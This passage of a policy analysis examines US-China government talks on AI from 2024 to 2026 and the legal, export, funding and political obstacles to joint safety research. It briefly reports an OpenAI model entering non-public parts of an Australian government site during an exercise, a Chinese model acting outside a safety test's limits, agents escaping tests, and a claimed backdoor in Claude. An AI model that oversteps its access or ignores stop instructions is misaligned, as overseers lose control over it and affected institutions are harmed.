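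The clearest lesson for a joint AI programme comes from the collapse of the Chinese programme, where strict supervision may have kept secrets safe but did not protect the work from a scandal that started elsewhere. AI researchers would face similar suspicion from the start, since American officials already accuse Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. Members of Congress also remain suspicious of ordinary research. In December 2025 two House committees criticised the Energy Department for funding work with Chinese scholars linked to the military, according to FDD's *Congressional Investigation Reveals Federal Research Funding Underwrote China’s Expanding Nuclear Program* (2025). The two governments could at least publish a signed account every year of what each had gained from a joint AI programme. If a scandal interrupted the work, officials who wanted to restart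 it could use these accounts to answer General Qian's question about whether it had been beneficial.

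## The government dialogues of 2024 and 2026

Between May 2024 and November 2026, American and Chinese leaders or officials discussed AI at six main meetings. They agreed on some principles, a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. They came closest to technical work on 10 November 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models before release.

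### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials first met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should talk about AI. White House and State Department officials led the American side, and foreign ministry officials led the Chinese one. They issued no joint statement. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. Both governments said they wanted to keep talking, but they held no second round before Biden left office.

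Biden and Xi made a more specific commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in nearly the same words. The commitment covers only that decision. Either military could still use AI to detect incoming missiles, for example, and a false alarm could lead a human to order a nuclear strike.

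An article from Tsinghua CISS calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and says the two countries should look for red lines both can accept. It suggests that scholars and retired officers continue this work in unofficial talks. Some of the work would be technical, such as studying how often a warning system raises false alarms, but the presidents did not set up a group to do it.

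### Beijing, May 2026

During President Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, Bessent said the delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also said Beijing wanted to talk because the United States was ahead in AI.

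On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not mention the protocol Bessent had promised. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that the United States had issued no similar statement and that the Chinese announcement gave no time frame.

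China had its own reasons to want a protocol. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Beijing at first suspected Anthropic's Mythos model was American hype. It then began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and deny China access, leaving Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, suggests in the same forum that Washington at least consider letting China benefit from such models for defence. That would involve much more technical contact than either government has proposed, and Anthropic has already refused a Chinese request for access to Mythos.

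### The trade talks and the Washington summit

The promised dialogue took four months to begin. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued in July that the dialogue would show Washington how advanced and how vulnerable China's AI was. That is a sensible reason to attend a meeting but a poor basis for joint research, because two teams that mainly want to learn about each other will both hold back.

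Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in the United States on the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington. This eighth round of trade talks between the two countries covered tariffs and new councils for trade and investment as well as AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. The earlier Geneva talks had taken place under a different arrangement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Bessent concentrated on setting up the incident channel.

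Trump and Xi approved the plan that week. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in which the two countries would discuss the technology's dangers and advantages, and said they had also agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The Chinese State Council's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, describes the purpose and the channel in the same words but with "AI" in place of "SI", and calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

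The two texts are so similar that the two governments probably negotiated the wording. Apart from the name of the technology, they differ mainly on timing. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the State Council said "in November 2026". Neither passage mentions testing, research or money.

### What the incident channel still lacks

People have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. By mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article also reports Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a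 technical failure in the other for an attack.

An incident in June 2026 shows how hard it would be to set a threshold for reporting incidents. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had accessed individual patients' records. If the same thing had happened to a Chinese health ministry, an American official might have considered it too minor to report, while a Chinese official who found the intrusion first might have suspected spying. A low threshold would prevent that misunderstanding but produce many alerts about trivial events.

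The channel would also depend on companies, because American officials can warn Beijing about an escaped agent only once they know about it, and the developer will usually find out first. Both countries have had such incidents. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the models that acted outside the intended limits of a safety test. Each country would therefore need its developers to report quickly to an office with access to the channel.

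The September texts provide only for communication, but the channel could lead to joint research if engineers from both countries examined the records after an alert and worked out together why the agent had misbehaved.

### Bessent's statement on testing

Bessent said at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times. He said they also expected to exchange practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology.

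This is the closest either government has publicly come to joint technical work. But Bessent described only an expectation, and he expected parallel research with exchange, as in several think-tank proposals for sharing testing methods.

Even a modest exchange could be useful, and officials could begin by comparing America's voluntary tests with China's compulsory ones. They could discuss how long testers have before a release, who can delay it, and when a developer must retest a model after changing it, without revealing secret prompts or knowledge of weapons. Kyle Chan of Brookings also thinks cooperation might start with limited technical information that isn't sensitive, though EconoTimes reports that he sees distrust as an obstacle.

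A second step could be to run one harmless test on the same open-weight model in both countries, which would be a small piece of joint research. Bessent did not propose this, but an exchange of testing methods would be a natural occasion to suggest it.

It is less clear whether China had agreed to the exchange. Shi and Liu (2026) covered the dinner for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*. They reported Bessent's remarks about shared risks and preventing misunderstandings but left out the testing exchange. They may have lacked space, since the article covered several speakers, but according to EconoTimes, the Chinese foreign ministry's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing either. Before the Shenzhen summit, then, the American side expected the exchange, but the Chinese side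 had not publicly confirmed it.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump called for cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The plan could include AI research, but the Chinese account does not mention any.

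BigGo Finance reported that Trump told NBC both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Without a definition, researchers do not know what to test. If the guardrail barred companies from releasing models that can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the two sides would need a test for that ability and a threshold for failure. If it barred agents from leaving their test environment, the two sides would need different tests and perhaps common rules for securing the computers.

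Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He could still accept an arrangement with China alone, so his opposition is a bigger problem for an international research fund or a UN programme than for an exchange between the two governments.

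The next day, Bessent announced the most definite result, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The scope is uncertain because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target might break the first version of the rule but not the second. In Xinhua's account, Xi called for human control of AI in general, but the account does not mention a military agreement. Biden and Xi's nuclear commitment was narrower, but both governments had put it in writing.

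Neither EconoTimes' description of the Chinese foreign ministry's account nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions an exchange on testing. Officials may have exchanged documents privately, or they may regard the presidents' conversation as the exchange promised for November, as the South Korean news agency Yonhap had expected in September. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the exchange took place or created an AI working group, technical body or budget for joint work.

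The two governments have moved faster on trade. Their Board of Trade launched a working group on agriculture in September, and BigGo Finance reports that the board held its first meeting on 13 November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, so AI may get little time.

### An opening, or too little to matter

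Dylan Welch of the German Marshall Fund expected little from the Washington summit because recent talks between the two countries had produced mostly frustration. Welch still saw a chance to build channels that the countries would need as AI became more dangerous. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in the summit's results, which included faster work on military crisis communications, but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. In China, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and said that the Beijing summit had put the subject into a more pragmatic framework.

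The sceptics also have good evidence. CSIS found little sign of meaningful progress in Beijing. It argues that both governments want the best AI models but fear what those models could do, and that neither has a comprehensive way to manage this conflict at home, let alone with a rival. If American officials have not decided which test results should stop a release, they can use the testing exchange only to tell their Chinese counterparts what individual companies do.

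Suspicion between the countries has also grown during the talks. Tsinghua CISS reports that American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, while China's vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned Claude internally. CISS warns that such measures could undermine the dialogue. In the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

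The optimists are right that the talks have become more substantial since 2024. The 2024 talks in Geneva led to no second round, but in 2026 the two governments named the dialogue, published matching texts and said when the next exchange would take place. The American position also shifted, as Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September but supported at least a minimum by November. The sceptics have so far been right about joint research, because the governments have not publicly assigned any researchers to it.

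### Treasury and trade officials in charge

The AI dialogue began under Bessent and He, who mainly handle trade. CBS News' *Bessent meets with Chinese counterpart ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) covers their September meeting. The two men already meet often and are senior enough to get quick decisions from their presidents, which gives the AI talks more momentum than the diplomats had in Geneva.

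It also ties AI to disputes over tariffs, rare earths and farm goods. A negotiator could offer to share a testing method in return for a trade concession, or cancel a technical meeting over a dispute about soybeans. This has not stopped the talks so far, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. But researchers on a two-year project would have reason to worry about a partnership that depends on the next round of trade talks.

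Trade officials also lack the expertise to run a technical exchange. Sheehan argues that talks can show how seriously each side takes a risk, but that works only if someone present can tell a careful test from a superficial one. The two governments would have to add specialists suited to each kind of work.

| Work | Americans to add | Chinese to add |
|---|---|---|
| Compare how each country tests models before release | Testers from CAISSI and the AI companies | Testers from Shanghai AI Laboratory or Tsinghua, and officials who register models |
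| Judge an incident alert | Cybersecurity analysts on call day and night | Analysts on call, with permission to speak to foreign officials |
| Discuss tests for weapons knowledge | Biologists and nuclear specialists from government laboratories | Government specialists in the same fields |
| Fund a joint project | Research funders and export-control lawyers | Research funders and officials who oversee data transfers |

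Bessent would find it awkward to bring in the American testers at CAISSI, which is part of the Commerce Department. Commerce also writes the chip restrictions that China objects to. Bessent had spoken publicly of differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over those restrictions, though he played them down after Shenzhen. Treasury would need Commerce's staff for talks that Treasury leads, and a Chinese delegation might wonder whether those staff had come to compare tests or to find out how well China was coping without the best chips.

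China's commerce ministry says it will handle follow-up to the trade talks, but it does not test AI models. The team led by He could invite researchers from CnAISDA, but the government would have to say whether those researchers were speaking for the state.

The first team could be small. If each country assigned six testers to the exchange full time, the American team would cost $1.8 million a year, assuming $300,000 per person for salary, travel and support. That is very little for the US government, but almost a fifth of CAISI's $10 million annual budget. Without extra money from Congress or the White House, the centre would have to take those testers off its work on American models.

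## Legal, security and political obstacles to funding

Six full-time testers on each side would cost the two governments very little, so money is not the main obstacle to a joint programme. Laws in both countries restrict what researchers can share and who can pay them. Each government also suspects the other's motives, and few politicians in Washington would gain from voting to fund the work. Most of these obstacles affect particular partners, topics or sources of money, and no American law in force forbids all joint research on AI safety.

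### Who pays for joint work now

Most joint work consists of co-written papers, which researchers produce on their ordinary salaries and grants. Non-profits support unofficial dialogues such as IDAIS, and Singapore's government has organised conferences that scientists from both countries attended. The American and Chinese governments pay for their own laboratories, testers and diplomats. As of early December 2026, they have announced neither a shared budget nor matching national budgets for a joint AI safety project.

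The US and Chinese governments have funded joint research in another field, clean energy. In 2009 Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao set up the US–China Clean Energy Research Center, with plans for at least $150 million over five years from public and private sources, half from each country. Each side could support its own researchers, so neither had to explain to its public why it was sending money to a rival. An AI programme could copy this arrangement, but clean energy was a much easier subject because neither government thought that a lead in cleaner coal plants would decide which country was the stronger military power.

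### Federal money

The best-known American restriction is the Wolf Amendment, which Congress first passed in 2011 and has renewed in its annual spending laws. It bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using their funds to work bilaterally with China or a Chinese-owned company unless a law specifically authorises it. Later versions also allow such work if the agency consults the FBI and certifies to Congress that the work will not leak sensitive technology.

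Of the agencies the amendment names, NASA is unlikely to host AI safety research, but the White House science office would be a natural coordinator for a national programme. The amendment does not name the Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing centre, or the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science.

In May 2026 the White House budget office (OMB, 2026) proposed a similar restriction for all federal grants, which would bar spending them on a "bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with a covered foreign country or entity. China would be covered because the US government already designates it a foreign adversary. The ban would also apply to travel and to indirect costs, which are a project's share of expenses such as buildings and administration.

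The Wolf Amendment restricts only bilateral work, so an American agency could try to avoid it by joining a project with many members. The proposed rule would also cover multilateral work, so a federal grant could not normally pay for the American part of an AI test in Singapore that included a Chinese state laboratory.

The rule would cover organizations that the Chinese state owns or controls, those with military or intelligence links, and those on certain federal lists. Tsinghua, a public university, would probably be covered. A private company such as Moonshot might not be, unless it had military links or appeared on a list. The restriction could therefore most affect the universities and public laboratories that do much of China's safety research.

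OMB would let the head of an agency approve a project as an exception after finding that it posed no risk to national security and was in the national interest. A president could therefore allow joint research without a new law, but an official would have to sign off on each exception. Few officials would do so readily after the Cox report ended the nuclear laboratories' work with China.

Other parts of the proposal would make any joint project harder to run. The American Physical Society's *Comment on Office of Management and Budget proposed rule* (2026) points out that senior political appointees would review grants, which would have to advance the president's priorities. Agencies could end a grant early if those priorities changed. Grants generally could not pay publication fees without special approval. Political review might occasionally help, since President Trump has agreed to an AI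 dialogue with China and an appointee could cite that when approving a study. The power to cancel grants would be a greater worry for a two-year project, because relations with China can change within weeks.

Congress has barred OMB from completing the rule, or issuing a similar one, until 11 December through a stopgap spending law. The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Because the same law kept the whole government open, the votes are weak evidence of what members think of research with China.

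*Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, from the biologists' association AIBS, calls for Congress to renew the block. It reports that NSF has removed from its draft policy the provisions that rested only on OMB's proposal, while other agencies are still adopting parts of the rule. NSF's decision is good news for university AI research, though OMB could still impose the rule on every agency once the block ends.

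The proposal has been unpopular with scientists. Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026) cites a Washington Post analysis of the nearly half a million public comments on the proposal, which found that about 88% of a sample of 50,000 were negative. The comments covered the whole rule, including its effect on peer review, so they do not measure support for working with China. China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) reports that critics fear a "near-complete decoupling" of the two countries' scientific communities. Both newspapers belong to the Chinese state and have a reason to publicise American criticism of the US government.

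Tighter limits also have support. A week after OMB published its proposal, the Washington Examiner's *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026) called for strict enforcement of the Wolf Amendment. H.R. 7273, a NASA bill, as introduced, has a section on restricting federal funds for certain Chinese space and scientific activities. If the section resembled the Wolf Amendment and became law, supporters would no longer need to renew the restriction every year.

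Researchers who take federal money must already disclose foreign support, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars members of "malign" foreign talent-recruitment programmes from federal research awards. An American scientist on a joint project would therefore do better to take no salary from the Chinese side.

### Agreements, exports and listed partners

A 1979 agreement between the US and Chinese governments sets terms for their agencies to cooperate on science and technology but provides no money. In December 2024 the two governments amended the agreement and extended it for five years from August 2024. The new version strengthens protection for intellectual property and researchers' safety, and adds terms on sharing data fairly. The State Department said the agreement covers only basic research and does not support the development of critical and emerging technologies, a category that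 includes AI.

A US agency could argue that measuring how AI systems fail is basic research and is therefore covered by the 1979 US–China science and technology agreement. This would be politically risky, and few agencies would try it without White House support. The two governments could instead sign a separate agreement on AI safety, which the 1979 agreement does not forbid.

American export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. If a professor in California shows controlled source code to a Chinese citizen in the next office, the law generally treats this as an export to China, known as a *deemed export*. US permanent residents are exempt.

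Universities can do most of their research without a licence because export controls do not apply to published information or to *fundamental research*, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The exemption holds only while the researchers are free to publish, but AI safety researchers often have good reasons to withhold some of their work. The exemption may not cover test questions they hide so that models cannot learn the answers, or details that reviewers remove from a paper because they would help someone defeat a safeguard.

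Losing the exemption does not always mean needing a licence. Ordinary technology can usually go to ordinary Chinese recipients without one. But a licence may be needed for tools that break into computers or for technical knowledge about dangerous pathogens.

The rules are much stricter for organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Exporters generally need a licence to send them any American goods, software or technology that the controls cover, even items that other Chinese buyers can get without one, and Commerce often rejects applications. Commerce added the company now called Z.ai to the list in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025. Yet Z.ai's chief scientist signed the Venice statement, and researchers from the academy contributed to the Singapore Consensus. An American can still write an openly published paper with either organisation,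 but would need a licence to lend it a server.

The 2026 National Defense Authorization Act requires an updated list of Chinese universities that do military research, according to the Association of American Universities' *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*. Many of China's leading technical universities do some military research, so the list could rule out strong computer science departments whose safety researchers have nothing to do with weapons.

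Some members of Congress want much stricter limits. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would stop Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese organisations. It has no exception for joint safety research, but it has not become law. The SAFE Research Act would have denied federal science funding to researchers with recent ties to institutions under a foreign adversary's control. Unlike under OMB's rule, a researcher could have lost federal funding over a collaboration that someone else had paid for. The House included the act in the defence bill in 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final version.

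### Chinese limits

China's rules are less clear because officials have wide discretion over what counts as sensitive. The government lists technologies that need an export licence, and in 2020 it added several kinds of AI, including personalised recommendation and speech technology. A Chinese company's unpublished training method might need a licence, but a list of test questions probably would not.

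Companies must also pass a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad. Since March 2024, data from academic cooperation has been exempt if it contains no personal information or important data. The exemption should cover a public model's answers to invented questions, but probably not records of how a model behaved while running part of a Chinese power grid.

China's secrecy laws are more troubling for researchers. The revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, covers documents and data related to national security and interests, as well as state secrets. A revised secrets law, in force since May 2024, requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could do harm if it leaked. A Chinese scientist may not know whether these laws cover the answer to an American's question about how laboratories test for dangerous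 abilities. A cautious scientist will decline to answer, and outsiders will not be able to tell how often that happens.

Chinese researchers may also be unable to travel to the United States. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid going there, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Chinese scientists have since attended international meetings on AI safety, including one in London in April 2026, so Beijing allows some trips abroad. A joint team could meet in Singapore or work online.

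### Where a joint study would stop

Suppose an American university and a state-backed Chinese laboratory want to measure how often AI agents continue after someone tells them to stop. They plan to write 500 tasks in English and Chinese and run each one five times in each language. They would test four open-weight models and two closed American ones, and keep 200 tasks secret so that developers could not train on them.

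A university planning a joint project would first need funding, which NASA could not normally provide. The National Science Foundation (NSF) could legally consider the project today, subject to its security checks, but if the Office of Management and Budget completed its rule, the university would need an exception from the head of NSF.

A joint project could apply to a private foundation instead, since OMB's proposal does not restrict non-federal money, but the foundation might not cover all of the American university's overheads. If the American half of the project had $300,000 in direct costs, overheads at 50% would be $150,000. A foundation that paid only 15% would cover $45,000. Because the proposed rule also covers indirect costs, the university would have to find the remaining $105,000 outside its federal grants.

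The university next checks whether the Chinese laboratory is on the Entity List. If it is, the university's lawyers will probably advise against the project. The team could in theory publish everything before sharing it, but researchers designing a test together need to exchange drafts, and the lawyers would have to be satisfied that the exemption for fundamental research covered each draft.

If the laboratory is not on the list, the 300 public tasks cause little difficulty, but the 200 secret ones need closer review. A task that involves breaking into a server might need a licence, while one about booking flights should not. Each team could write 100 of the secret tasks and keep them in its own country, which would also reduce the number of drafts that Chinese officials might want to see.

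The two teams could not run the full study together on the two closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict access to their models in China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The American team could test those models alone and share only the scores, but the Chinese team would then have to accept half of the most interesting results without checking them.

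The Chinese laboratory would need its own approvals, and its managers might want to read the paper before publication. The American university could agree to a short review but should not accept a veto, because it would lose its freedom to publish and possibly its exemption from export controls.

A smaller version of the study, using private money, open-weight models and harmless tasks, could probably start now, but it would reveal nothing about the closed models.

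### The distillation dispute

American developers have become more reluctant to give Chinese researchers access to their models because of *distillation*, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer can gain some of the stronger model's ability without seeing its weights.

On 8 September 2026 three American government agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of this kind. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the six include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless" and, according to ABC News, accused the United States of suppressing Chinese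 companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry".

Outsiders will find it hard to determine how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. Text on the internet now contains many answers from American models, so a model trained on it can acquire some of their traits without its developer intending it. A developer's records of its users' questions would be better evidence, but they are commercially sensitive, and a rival would not trust a summary of them.

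The dispute matters for joint research because testing and distillation both involve recording a model's answers. In the study of agents, 500 tasks in two languages with five attempts each would produce 5,000 records per model. That is small for a training set, but each record would show how an agent worked through a long task, which is more valuable than a one-line reply. An American company could reasonably object to sending those records to a Chinese laboratory even if it trusted the scientists there.

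Proponents of cooperation can fairly reply that much of the work avoids this problem. Researchers can use open-weight models, which their developers already let anyone copy, and for closed models they can exchange scores or cryptographic proofs. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that the official dialogue could take up distillation in later meetings, once the two sides trust each other more. The dispute has not stopped the talks so far, as Bessent and He met 12 days after the accusation, but opening a joint laboratory is harder than holding talks when one side accuses the other of theft.

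### Chip controls

The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China and tightened the rules again in November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It targets companies that rent chips abroad because they cannot import them. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say the new curbs could test the improvement in relations between the two countries.

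The proposal for a shared computing cluster in a third country faces the greatest obstacles. If Chinese companies could use a large part of the cluster, its operator might need a licence, and American officials would ask how the operator planned to stop those companies from training commercial models on it. Limiting access to academics would make the proposal easier to defend. The study of agents needs far less computing power, and a few rented machines in each country should be enough.

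A problem specific to joint work on verification is that engineers need to test their devices on the chips developers use. They could start with the H200, but the tests would become less realistic as companies moved to newer chips.

Chip controls and safety cooperation can coexist in principle. In an essay in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that the United States should keep its chip restrictions and that slowing AI development worldwide "will require cooperation with China". This position makes sense for an American who fears a Chinese lead, but it looks much worse from Beijing. If both countries slow down while only one of them can buy the best chips, the country that is behind is likely to stay behind.

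China's foreign ministry responded to the essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". Joint research should be easier for China to accept than a slowdown, because studying why agents ignore instructions would not require Chinese companies to stop building anything.

### Helping a rival and containing one

Many American politicians do not want to help China. Trump often says that the country that leads in AI "wins", and has argued that regulating the technology could let China overtake the United States. A joint safety project is an easy target for this argument, because opponents only have to ask why taxpayers should help Chinese laboratories, while supporters have to explain the difference between a test and a training method.

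One reply, made by the former American officials, is that contact shows Washington where China's AI is vulnerable. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, even raised the possibility of exploiting those weaknesses. This argument might persuade sceptical senators, but it would also confirm the worst fears of Chinese officials deciding whether to let scientists take part.

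Choosing topics such as verification is a better answer, because American supporters then do not have to claim that they are secretly winning.

Chinese suspicions partly mirror American ones. Chen told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" attitude as the main problem, because Washington wants to widen its lead. Chinese scholars such as Dong suspect that talk of safety helps to shut out competitors. The American testing centre has a mandate to promote American dominance of standards, which makes this suspicion hard to dismiss.

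Dong's answer is to build verification tools without waiting for trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua makes a similar point to Lim and Kok about the incident channel, which only requires the countries to admit that they share some weaknesses. Both arguments are convincing for a well-designed tool, but they help less at the start, when someone has to trust a foreign partner enough to fund the first version.

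Beijing also has domestic reasons for caution. The government wants Chinese companies to catch up and objects to measures that could hold them back. An official would be in serious trouble for approving a joint project that leaked a company's secrets, but would probably suffer no consequences for letting the application wait. American officials face much the same incentives.

Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News that Trump and Xi did not need a formal agreement and could "create political space" by acknowledging that AI threatens both countries. They have since done roughly that, which protects officials who attend meetings. But an official who commits money needs something more specific, such as a written instruction naming the project and the agency in charge.

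### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Bills that have not passed by then, including Hawley's, will lapse, and their supporters will have to introduce them again. Committees will also have new leaders, who decide which bills get a hearing.

This may not produce money for research with China. Congress has renewed the Wolf Amendment under both parties, and distrust of Beijing is one of the few things they agree on. Democrats who want stronger AI safety rules may prefer to fund the American testing centre first, because it has so little money. Some of them would also hesitate to give Trump credit for an agreement with Xi.

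The new Congress could still help in modest ways, by extending the block on OMB's rule or writing an exception for AI safety research into the next version. It could also fund the testing centre to work with foreign partners. Advocates would have a better chance with a small, named project than with a general appeal for cooperation, because members could see what China would receive.

### What each obstacle blocks

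The obstacles differ a great deal in how much joint work they would stop and in who could remove them.

| Obstacle | What it blocks | What would allow work to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf Amendment | Bilateral work with money from NASA or the White House science office | Money from another agency or a foundation |
| OMB's proposed grant rule | Most grant-funded work with Chinese state bodies, if OMB completes the rule | Private money, or an exception from the head of an agency |
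| Science and technology agreement | Official cooperation on developing AI under that agreement | A separate agreement on AI safety |
| Export controls and the Entity List | Sharing sensitive unpublished technology, and most exchanges with listed partners | Open publication, a different partner or a licence |
| Chinese secrecy and data rules | Work with sensitive data, and sometimes travel | Invented data, online meetings and written approval |
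| Distillation dispute | Chinese access to closed American models and detailed records of their answers | Open-weight models, or an exchange of scores |
| Chip controls | Large shared clusters and tests on the newest chips | Small experiments on chips that both sides can buy |
| Hawley's bill | All joint AI research by Americans, if Congress passed it | A new exception in the bill |

Only Hawley's bill would bar nearly all joint research, and it is not law. Either government could have nearly the same effect on an official programme by refusing to cooperate. If Beijing will not let its scientists take part, or Washington will not let an agency pay, changing the research topic will not help.

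A foundation could fund small projects on open-weight models much sooner than the two governments could agree on a programme. Some projects would still need official consent. For example, a foundation could pay engineers to build a device that measures computing in data centres, but it could not install the device in a Chinese data centre without Beijing's permission.
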